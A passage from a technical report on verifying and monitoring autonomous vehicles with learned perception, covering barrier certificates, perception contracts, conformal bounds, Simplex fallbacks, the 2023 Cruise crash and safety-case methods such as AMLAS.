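Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, such as the next five seconds. A barrier certificate can cover all future time. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, B is decreasing, whatever the permitted error.

The system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out.

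For the car in its lane, B(x) = x² − 1 works. At the start it is at most 0.64 − 1 = −0.36, and outside the lane it is at least 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. It equals zero at x = 1 and x = −1, where

dB/dt = 2x × dx/dt = −2x² − 2xw ≤ −2 + 1 = −1

The car therefore never gets more than 1 m from the centre. If the error could reach 1.2 m, this B would fail the third condition, but x² − 1.7 would still work. If the error could exceed 1.5 m, no barrier would exist, because a constant error of that size would steer the car out of its lane.

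Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one. Engineers search for a certificate among polynomials, or train a neural network to serve as one and then verify it. If the search fails, the system may still be safe.

### Deductive proof

Differential dynamic logic, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed, can prove a property for all values of a parameter at once. Its formulas describe programs that mix ordinary instructions with differential equations. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of program α. For a car braking at a constant rate a, at speed v and distance d from a pedestrian, one can prove

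v² ≤ 2ad → [d′ = −v, v′ = −a & v ≥ 0] d ≥ 0

In words, if the car has room to stop now, it will not hit the pedestrian while it brakes. The condition v ≥ 0 ends the run when the car stops. The proof uses the quantity 2ad − v². Its rate of change is 2a(−v) − 2v(−a) = 0, so if it starts at zero or above, it stays there. Then 2ad is at least v², which is never negative, so d is never negative either.

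This proves the braking part of the stopping-distance formula for every speed and every positive braking rate, without solving the equations. A computer program, KeYmaera X, checks each step. *Slow Down, Move Over* used this logic for its theorems about safe distances. However, someone often has to supply the key quantity, here 2ad − v², and a network with thousands of weights is hard to express in such a formula. Engineers can instead prove that any controller obeying a simple rule is safe, then check separately that the network's commands obey the rule.

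### What the tools managed in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the July results for neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some of which have several variants. "Refuted" in the table means the tool found a run that breaks the specification.

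| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The immrax row is not quite comparable with the others, because immrax models the network as reacting continuously instead of at intervals. The report is also inconsistent about one of its two refutations, which the accompanying text calls a proof.

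All four tools proved safety on the benchmark closest to the braking example. In it, a car follows another on cruise control, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the network must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. Each proof took at most four seconds. The quadrotor, a drone with 12 state variables, was much harder. CORA took 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach's result was inconclusive.

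Training a controller on whole sets of states can make the proof easier. In a navigation task, the verification tool CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify one trained conventionally.

Two benchmarks remain at least partly unsolved. No tool has solved the spacecraft docking problem, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. On the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, only CORA succeeded, and only for a starting set with 40% of the required width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the required volume. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster.

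These controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. They receive the state of the system as numbers, so none of them has to estimate the other car's position from an image.

### Contracts for perception

Analysts could add a mathematical model of the camera to the loop. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), geometric models work well for structured scenes such as runways but poorly elsewhere. Generative networks can imitate a camera in a wider range of scenes, but their designers aim for varied images, whereas a proof needs a tight set of possible images.

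A perception contract leaves the pictures out of the proof. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map from each true state to a set of permitted estimates, with two conditions:

- Conformance: the real perception system always returns an estimate from the permitted set.
- Correctness: the system stays safe whichever permitted estimate the controller receives.

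Engineers can prove correctness with reachability analysis, but they have to test conformance on data.

In the braking example, suppose the contract allows a distance error of at most 2 m. On a dry road the car needs 19.0 m to stop. A reported distance of 21.0 m could mean a true distance of 19.0 m, so the car must start braking before the reported distance falls below 21.0 m. Because the car travels 1.4 m between pictures, it should brake at the first report of 22.4 m or less. A short proof then shows that the car stops in time if the contract holds.

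If engineers know only that the contract holds in 99.9% of emergencies, the proof doesn't cover the other 0.1%. It therefore bounds the failure rate at 10⁻³, a thousand times the allowed 10⁻⁶. The true rate may be far lower, since a 3 m error doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but the proof can't show that.

Li and colleagues applied contracts to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, beginning 2.3 km from touchdown. They varied the brightness and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm fits a contract to sampled pictures, computes the reachable sets, and discards difficult lighting conditions until the proof succeeds. After 12 rounds it had found a set of conditions in which any aircraft that kept to the contract would land safely. It had removed some conditions with normal brightness because glare from the sun hid the runway markings. The aircraft broke the safety rule in eight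 of ten simulated landings in the discarded conditions and in none of 30 landings in the accepted ones.

The contract held for only 92.4% of the 40,000 sampled pictures. During the 30 landings it held for 98.6% of about 30,000 pictures, which still leaves about 14 violations per landing. Strictly, then, the theorem did not apply to a typical landing, and one of the 30 flights left the computed reachable set. The 30 safe landings are encouraging test results, but they do not prove that the system is safe.

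During operation the car knows the reported distance but not the true one, so it needs the contract in reverse. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns how large the error might be for each report. Miao and colleagues use a similar idea in simulated cruise control, where the car considers the true states that could have produced a report and acts as if the riskiest were the true one. This prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the contract did not fully hold.

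### Where the 99.9% can come from

Conformal prediction can turn a sample of errors into a bound like the one in the braking example. Suppose engineers record the largest distance error in each of N emergencies. Let Z be the largest error in the next one. The method assumes that the N + 1 emergencies are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order.

If so, Z is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest among the N + 1 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error is therefore at least k/(N + 1). To make that chance at least 1 − α, engineers choose

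k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and use the k-th smallest error as the bound. With 999 emergencies and α = 0.001, k is 999, so the bound is the largest error on record. If that was 2 m, the contract holds in the next emergency with a probability of at least 99.9%.

This requires no knowledge of the network or of how its errors are distributed. But guaranteeing a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁶ would require 999,999 recorded emergencies, or about 100 million hours of driving. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the samples engineers might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a bound that is too small.

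The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of situation separately. If 1% of emergencies happen in fog, a contract that holds in 99.9% of all emergencies could fail in a tenth of the foggy ones.

Exchangeability is a demanding assumption, and successive pictures of the same pedestrian don't satisfy it, so the example uses one number per emergency. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative: computing a separate bound for each time step and dividing α among the steps. For the 15 pictures on a dry road, each bound would need α = 0.001/15, and so at least 14,999 recorded emergencies.

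A single bound on distance error for the whole approach is often too loose, since errors may be much larger at 40 m than at 20 m. Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and give each its own bound. On a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave significantly smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time.

However the regions are chosen, the guarantee no longer holds if the car moves to a city with different street lighting, because the new emergencies are not exchangeable with the old ones. Emergencies staged on a test track are not exchangeable with real ones either, although staging them is the obvious way to collect a thousand quickly.

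### A table of errors in place of the camera

A contract treats every permitted error alike, however rare. Probabilistic abstraction instead replaces the camera and network with a table of how often each error occurs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing system that Fremont and colleagues tested by falsification.

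They sorted the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then compared the network's answers with the correct classes on 11,108 images. The network chose the right position class for 62.39% of images and the right heading class for 69.99%. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, the network reported this correctly 67.5% of the time, a turn to one side 30.4% of the time, and a turn to the other side 2.1% of the time.

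Combining these frequencies with a simple controller and aircraft model gave a Markov chain. A program called PRISM then computed the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway (stray more than 8 m from the centreline) or turn by more than 35 degrees. One calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the table does not depend on the size of the network.

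The researchers also added a check that rejects an image if the network's internal values resemble those that accompanied earlier errors. The check accepted 9,125 of the images (82.1%), and the network's accuracy on those was 65.78% for position and 76% for heading. Adding the check lowered the computed probability of an accident.

The frequencies are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the results. The software could complete only four steps within two hours. The analysis also assumes that the images are independent samples from a source that never changes.

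Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much that assumption can hide. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability of straying too far over 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time:

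| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Both sets of images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the figure for darkness. Pooling in effect picks the lighting at random again at every step, although real lighting doesn't switch between bright and dark in a fraction of a second. Separate tables for each lighting condition fix this, but they still treat errors as independent from step to step once the aircraft's state is known, so they can understate the danger when errors cluster.

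### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of proof to advanced AI in general. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Wing's E, M ⊨ P has the same structure, and Wing and Seshia are both co-authors of the paper.

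Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, where safety matters. Models of anything as complicated as a human body or a city are rough approximations, and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail to predict what will happen. Dickson also argues that even with a valid proof, people would have to keep physically inspecting the machine in use to confirm that it still matches the one in the proof.

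Specifications face a similar objection. If engineers can't define a pedestrian, they are unlikely to be able to define harm to society.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything, because it can include its own uncertainty. The lane example does this by allowing any error up to 0.5 m. A specification can also be narrow. "Do not leave the lane" covers only a small part of safety, but it is precise and worth proving.

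This is a good reply where engineers control the system's surroundings, as in a warehouse closed to people. It is weaker on a public road, where the model has to leave out some behaviour because no car could pass if it included everything. Bensalem and colleagues, who work on verification, conclude that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees for learned components, and recommend statistical guarantees instead. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework also allows for statistical guarantees, so the disagreement is partly about how strong a guarantee has to be to count as one.

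### Proofs written by AI

The labor that proofs require has been another obstacle. The seL4 kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but its proof took about 20 person-years. AI systems are now quickly reducing this labor. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language that automates much of the proof), 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny task, where only the proof hints are missing, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

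In 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described a larger example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Anthropic's Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A programmer, Kiran Gopinathan, later fed many malformed inputs to the new library and found a memory error in Lean's supporting software and a crash in an unverified part of the library. The theorem was correct but covered neither fault.

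A language model's unreliable reasoning matters little when it writes a proof, because a small, trusted program checks the finished proof. The same approach should work for barrier certificates and the key quantities in differential dynamic logic, which are hard to find but easy to check. Developers could also supply proofs for the code around the network, including the controller and the braking logic, with reasonable effort.

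A proof checker cannot confirm that a specification or a model of the world is right. Zheng and colleagues suggest using language models to draft the contracts between perception and the rest of the system, but say engineers should not trust them to validate those contracts. In the braking example, an AI system could easily prove that if the car's distance error is at most 2 m and its brakes achieve 8 m/s², the car stops in time. Engineers would still have to measure the brakes on a track and the distance error on the road.

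## Monitoring and fallback during operation

Engineers measure a car's braking performance and distance errors before release, but those measurements can go out of date. Tyres wear, lenses get dirty, and a network's distance error may stay below 2 m in one city but exceed it in the next. A run-time monitor checks for such problems while the car drives. When a check fails, the car switches to a simpler fallback behaviour, such as braking to a stop.

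### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. The capable controller runs the system until it nears an unsafe state, and then a switch gives control to the simple one. The system can therefore tolerate faults in its learned parts, as Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper co-written by Sha that extends the design.

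The switch must act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. In the braking example, the simple controller just brakes as hard as the road allows. Suppose the switch decides ten times a second. If it leaves the capable controller in charge at distance d from the pedestrian, the car will be v × 0.1 s closer at the next decision, and it must still have room to stop then:

d − v × 0.1 s ≥ v × 0.5 s + v²/(2a)

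The right-hand side is the stopping distance. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.4 m between decisions, so the switch must act when the distance falls below:

- Dry road: 19.0 m + 1.4 m = 20.4 m
- Wet road: 26.2 m + 1.4 m = 27.6 m

A car that used the dry-road threshold on a wet road would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. Using the wet-road threshold everywhere is safe, but the car would brake 7.2 m earlier than necessary on dry roads. The simple controller is easy to verify, but deciding when to switch to it still requires knowing how far away the pedestrian is and how slippery the road is.

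### Shielding

Simplex hands over control completely. A shield instead checks each action before the car carries it out and blocks or replaces only the unsafe ones.

Suppose the car is 28 m from the pedestrian on a wet road. Holding its speed for another tenth of a second requires 27.6 m, so the shield allows it. Accelerating at 3 m/s² for that time would raise the speed to 14.2 m/s and require 28.6 m, so the shield blocks it. At the next decision the car is 26.6 m away, and the shield allows only braking.

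A shield must check further ahead than the next action. If it checked only that the car would not hit anything in the next tenth of a second, it would allow full speed until the car was 1.4 m from the pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues express this requirement in their proof by assuming a set of states from which the safety software can always find a safe action that leads to another state in the set. Braking satisfies this assumption if the pedestrian stands still, but not if the pedestrian may step out at any distance from the car.

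### What a monitor can check

| What the monitor checks | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A pedestrian's position jumps 10 m in a tenth of a second | Plausible errors, such as a pedestrian who never appears in the output |
| Operating conditions | A rain sensor reports more rain than the operational domain allows | Failures in permitted conditions |
| Agreement between sensors | Lidar detects an object where the camera network reports clear road | Objects that both sensors miss |
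| The network's own uncertainty | The score for "pedestrian" is close to the threshold | Confident errors, and objects with no score at all |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A picture differs greatly from the training pictures | Errors on familiar-looking pictures |
| Assumptions of a proof | Successive distance reports are inconsistent | Errors that stay constant |

Checks on physical limits are the oldest and easiest to verify. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that traditional monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings. For a network that processes camera images, no simple instrument measures whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. A monitor can still look for outputs that are inconsistent over time, such as a label that keeps changing. The software in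 the Tempe crash would have triggered such a monitor repeatedly.

A network's own scores are a convenient measure of uncertainty because the network already produces them. A threshold on them gives the network a "reject option", where the car uses its fallback whenever the score is too uncertain. But the score may be meaningless where the network had no training data. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, trained a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network to predict when a mobile robot would turn sharply right. It was almost 100% accurate on the training data but only 66% accurate on test data from a wider range of situations, and it remained highly confident in regions with no training examples. A missed pedestrian is even harder to catch this way. As *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar-based object detectors, points out, the network may produce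 no candidate detection, which leaves no score to check.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs try to fill this gap by comparing each new input with the training data. One method works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training pictures and record the values inside it.
2. Calculate the average of these values for each class of object, and how much they vary.
3. For each new picture, measure how far its internal values are from the nearest average, relative to the usual variation.
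4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Other detectors use a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct images, instead of the original one. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those the second network was trained on.

Dario and colleagues cite findings that networks handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs is at best a rough guide to errors. In the braking example, it might raise an alarm in light fog that the network handles correctly, but raise none when the network misses a pedestrian whose coat matches the wall on an ordinary afternoon. Some monitors are therefore designed to predict the errors themselves. Păsăreanu and colleagues added such a check to TaxiNet, but the network still misjudged the aircraft's position class in a third of the images that passed it.

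A monitor can also check whether the assumptions of a proof hold. Suppose the perception contract allows distance errors of up to 2 m in either direction, and the network reports a standing pedestrian at 30 m and then, a tenth of a second later, at 33 m. The car has moved 1.4 m closer, so the two errors differ by 4.4 m. Errors within the contract can differ by at most 4 m, so at least one report exceeds the limit. However, if every reported distance were 5 m too long, the distances would fall by exactly 1.4 m each time and the check would miss the error.

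### Why most alarms are false

When problems are rare, most alarms are false, even with a good detector. Suppose a detector of unfamiliar inputs raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The car examines ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the detector raises about 36 false alarms an hour. If one picture in 100,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of those, it raises 0.34 correct alarms an hour. About 99% of its alarms are therefore false. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one ordinary picture in 100,000.

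A car that braked hard at every alarm would be useless, and dangerous to anyone behind it. Engineers can make it brake only after several alarms in a row. The table shows one case where false alarms are independent and one where half of them are followed by another in the next picture. An unbroken run counts as one alarm.

| Alarms needed in a row | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, clustered | Extra distance before braking |
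|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.036 | 9 | 1.4 m |
| 3 | 0.000036 | 4.5 | 2.8 m |

If false alarms are independent, requiring three in a row before the car stops reduces needless emergency stops to one in about 28,000 hours, which would meet the earlier limit of one in 10,000 hours. But if false alarms cluster, the car still stops needlessly more than four times an hour. Clustering is probably more realistic, since a reflection that makes one picture look odd will usually still be there in the next.

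Waiting also delays the car's reaction when the alarm is correct. The car travels another 2.8 m in that time, so the switching distance rises to 23.2 m on a dry road and 30.4 m on a wet one. Assuming its misses are independent, the detector catches all of the first three unfamiliar pictures only 86% of the time (0.95³). The car never reacts to something unfamiliar that appears in only one or two pictures.

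Needless braking has caused harm. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed an investigation into driverless taxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reports that Cruise's vehicles contributed to ten crashes. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The investigators also analysed 7,632 hard-braking events. That figure includes every event above certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so it is not a count of false alarms. Cruise recalled the software because it could make vehicles brake unexpectedly, for instance in response to a nonexistent risk ahead.

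### Synergistic Simplex

A fallback that triggers less often, or responds more gently, would avoid some of this harm. Bansal and colleagues tried to achieve both without losing the safety proof.

They started from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a safety layer checks the learned driving software. The safety layer uses lidar and a geometric algorithm that groups nearby laser points into objects without deciding what they are. Its developers proved that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

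kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m, an obstacle 27.6 m away must be at least 0.75 m tall. That covers a standing child, but the guarantee would cover a person lying on the road, perhaps 0.3 m high, only within 5 m. A car could stop in that distance on a dry road only if it were travelling at about 20 km/h or less. The formula therefore determines a maximum safe speed for the smallest obstacle that engineers want to cover.

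When the learned software misses an obstacle that matters, Perception Simplex stops the car. But it cannot tell which lane the obstacle is in, so it also stops for harmless objects beside the road. Synergistic Simplex adds two links:

- From the safety layer to the learned software. If the learned software proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer reports the obstacle and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan is unsafe too.
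- From the learned software to the safety layer. The safety layer uses the learned lane markings to respond by location. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

The second link breaks the traditional rule that safety software must not rely on anything unverified. Bansal and colleagues prove that the link preserves the original guarantee if the learned function neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. They prohibit functions that feed into the detector, because one fault in such a function could disable both the detector and its check.

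They tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs per setup. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned software's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
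| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The replanning link was tested separately in another simulator, nuPlan, because the learned driving software in CARLA could not accept new constraints. In nuPlan, the car got past an obstacle in its lane and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both links together.

Ten runs without a collision provide little evidence about the failure rate, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the sensors never fail and that every obstacle is stationary, although its guarantee also holds for obstacles that move away from the car. These assumptions cover the standing pedestrian in the braking example but not one who walks into the road.

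The lane link also adds a risk. If lane detection also fails, the safety layer may place an obstacle in the next lane when it is straight ahead. Bansal and colleagues' formulas show that when both lane and obstacle detection fail, a crash can be more likely than with Perception Simplex, though no more likely than with the learned software alone. They treat this double failure as outside the guarantee, since a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. This exclusion is reasonable if the two failures rarely coincide, but heavy rain could easily cause both.

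### Acting on the worst plausible distance

Miao and colleagues correct the estimates that the controller receives, so they need no separate safety layer. A second network learns the range of true states that could have produced each estimate. If the camera network in the braking example estimates 24 m and the range is 20 m to 26 m, the car acts as if the distance were 20 m. On a dry road, the car then brakes, because 20 m is below the switching distance of 20.4 m.

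The second network was trained on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. The system was then tested in 54 cruise-control scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car stayed safe in all 54. With the real camera networks, it stayed safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and it crashed or left its lane in all 45 with rain or fog. The correction prevented all 15 failures with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third.

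The theorem guarantees safety if the range always contains the true state. On test data, it did so 91.2% of the time. The method is therefore a useful correction for rain and fog, but it is not nearly reliable enough to serve as a fallback when the target is one failure per million emergencies.

### Choosing where to stop

Most fallbacks for cars end in a stop, but stopping in a traffic lane can itself cause a crash, as it did when a Waymo stopped just past an entrance ramp on US 101. Cruise (2024) filed documents with a California regulator that describe five levels of response to faults in its cars:

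| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Keep working until the end of the day |
| Tolerable | Finish the trip under tighter limits, then return for repair |
| Driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer out of high-risk places such as junctions |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

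The last response leaves the car in the worst place but requires the least perception. To pull over, a car must find a free space and check that its path across the lanes is clear. A fault that gives the car reason to pull over may also prevent it from doing so safely.

Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal.

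### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and included a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the crash, so a monitor that looked only for broken parts would have had nothing to report. It traced the dragging to the following sequence:

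| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision but wrongly places it at the side of the car |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then almost immediately starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because the pedestrian's body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

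The collision software calculated the point of impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just before. The lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It therefore triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop it would have triggered for a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but a map error caused the software to reject the spot.

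The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The check that ended the manoeuvre used only wheel speeds, a simple physical measurement that does not depend on recognising a person. It probably prevented a much longer drag, since the car could have travelled up to 30 m, but it did not take effect until four seconds after the car began to pull over.

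Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited briefly for remote staff. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over, and one of them later reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. Koopman also warns readers to assume that Cruise's reports present the company as favourably as possible, and parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out. But the findings about the pull-over are damaging to Cruise, so they are more credible than the judgements that favour the company, such as that the taxi may have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

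Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise said that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash. NHTSA closed its investigation after Cruise had stopped operating.

Staying put after a collision is a better fallback here because the car does not need to locate the person. A stopped car blocks a lane, however, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move. NHTSA separately investigated immobilised Cruise vehicles and found no crashes or injuries among the incidents it reviewed. This supports a short wait on city streets, though not necessarily on a freeway.

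### Independent sensing

Because a fallback needs perception, designers usually give it its own sensor and a different algorithm. Running a second copy of the same network would help much less, because both copies would make the same mistakes. Schneider and colleagues recommend several layers of supervision, with a simple, conventional layer as the last line of defence and the others good enough that this last layer should never have to act.

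In the braking example, suppose the camera network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 because their coat matches the wall behind them. Lidar measures distance, so the match hardly affects it. If a lidar detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, independently of the camera, both fail in one emergency in 10 million, which is a tenth of the allowance.

This result depends on the two sensors failing independently. If one emergency in 100,000 involves someone lying on the road in heavy spray, and neither sensor detects them, the failure rate is at least ten times the allowance. Engineers could show that joint failures are rarer than one in a million by observing 3 million emergencies with no joint failure, but the whole car would have needed the same amount of testing without the second sensor. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs.

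A second sensor also adds false alarms if either sensor alone can trigger braking. If both must agree, the car misses every pedestrian that either one misses. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, but *TRIM* notes that extra sensors just for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production vehicles. The Cruise taxi already had both lidar and cameras. When the pedestrian was too close for the lidar to detect properly, a camera still showed her legs, but the software did not use that image to keep the car stopped.

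## Building the safety case and judging it

Brake tests on a track, a proof about the controller and simulated drives in fog each support a different part of the claim that a car is safe. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument that an independent assessor can follow and challenge.

### Claims, context, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops within 26.2 m on a wet road". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects a claim to whatever supports it, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. The context states where the claim applies. If the context changes from a wet road to an icy one, the same test report no longer supports the claim.

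Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. Boxes at the side hold the context and assumptions. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers favour these diagrams, while industry typically writes free text, which is easier to produce but harder to check. Either way, the cases are long, and a preliminary one for airport surface surveillance ran to 200 pages.

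A very small case for the braking example might contain the parts below. The last column shows where each kind of uncertainty enters.

| Part | Content | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The car fails to stop for a pedestrian in at most one emergency in a million | Specification: nobody has an exact definition of "pedestrian" |
| Context | City streets in daylight, dry or wet, at up to 50 km/h, with one emergency per 100 hours | Environmental: the streets may contain things nobody listed |
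| Argument | The car stops if it recognises the pedestrian in time and brakes as hard as assumed | Completeness: there may be other ways to fail |
| Recognition claim | Recognition fails in at most 9 emergencies in 10 million. Evidence: labelled pictures, simulated runs, a lidar cross-check | Learned component: untested pictures, and distribution shift after release |
| Braking claim | Brakes and computers fail in at most 1 emergency in 10 million. Evidence: track tests, fault analysis | Aleatoric: grip varies. Epistemic: few tests used worn tyres |

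The argument in the third row looks obvious, but it has a gap. The two lower claims support the main one only if nothing else can stop the car from braking in time. In logical form:

complete → ((recognises in time and brakes as assumed) → stops)

A claim of completeness also needs its own evidence. A team's statement that it found no other hazards is poor evidence unless the team explains how it looked for them. For example, a case with only these two branches would have had no place for the one-second delay that Uber's software imposed on emergency braking in the Tempe crash.

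The order in which engineers split a claim also matters. If they start with subsystems, they have to show that a car made of safe subsystems is always safe, which is hard. If they start with hazards, they only have to show that they have found every subsystem that contributes to each hazard.

A team can start the safety case before it has any evidence and use the case to record what the team does not yet know. This record is particularly useful when the team combines methods. For example, one tool might flag suspicious lines in the braking code, and a second might try to prove that each suspected error can't happen. The second tool makes the first one's results more reliable, but only if both assume the same inputs from the rest of the car. The safety case is a natural place to record that assumption and assign someone to check it.

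### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It is designed for networks that engineers train on labelled data before release. The journal version by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrates the six stages with a camera network that detects stop signs:

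1. **Scope.** Engineers start from the car's hazards and state what the component must do, without mentioning machine learning. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into something developers can measure. Here it is a mean average precision (a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes) of at least 0.90, across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
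3. **Data.** They define what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic pictures because too few show heavy rain.
4. **Learning.** Developers log each design choice with its reason. If several trained networks pass the internal tests, they choose the one with the best balance between misses and false detections.
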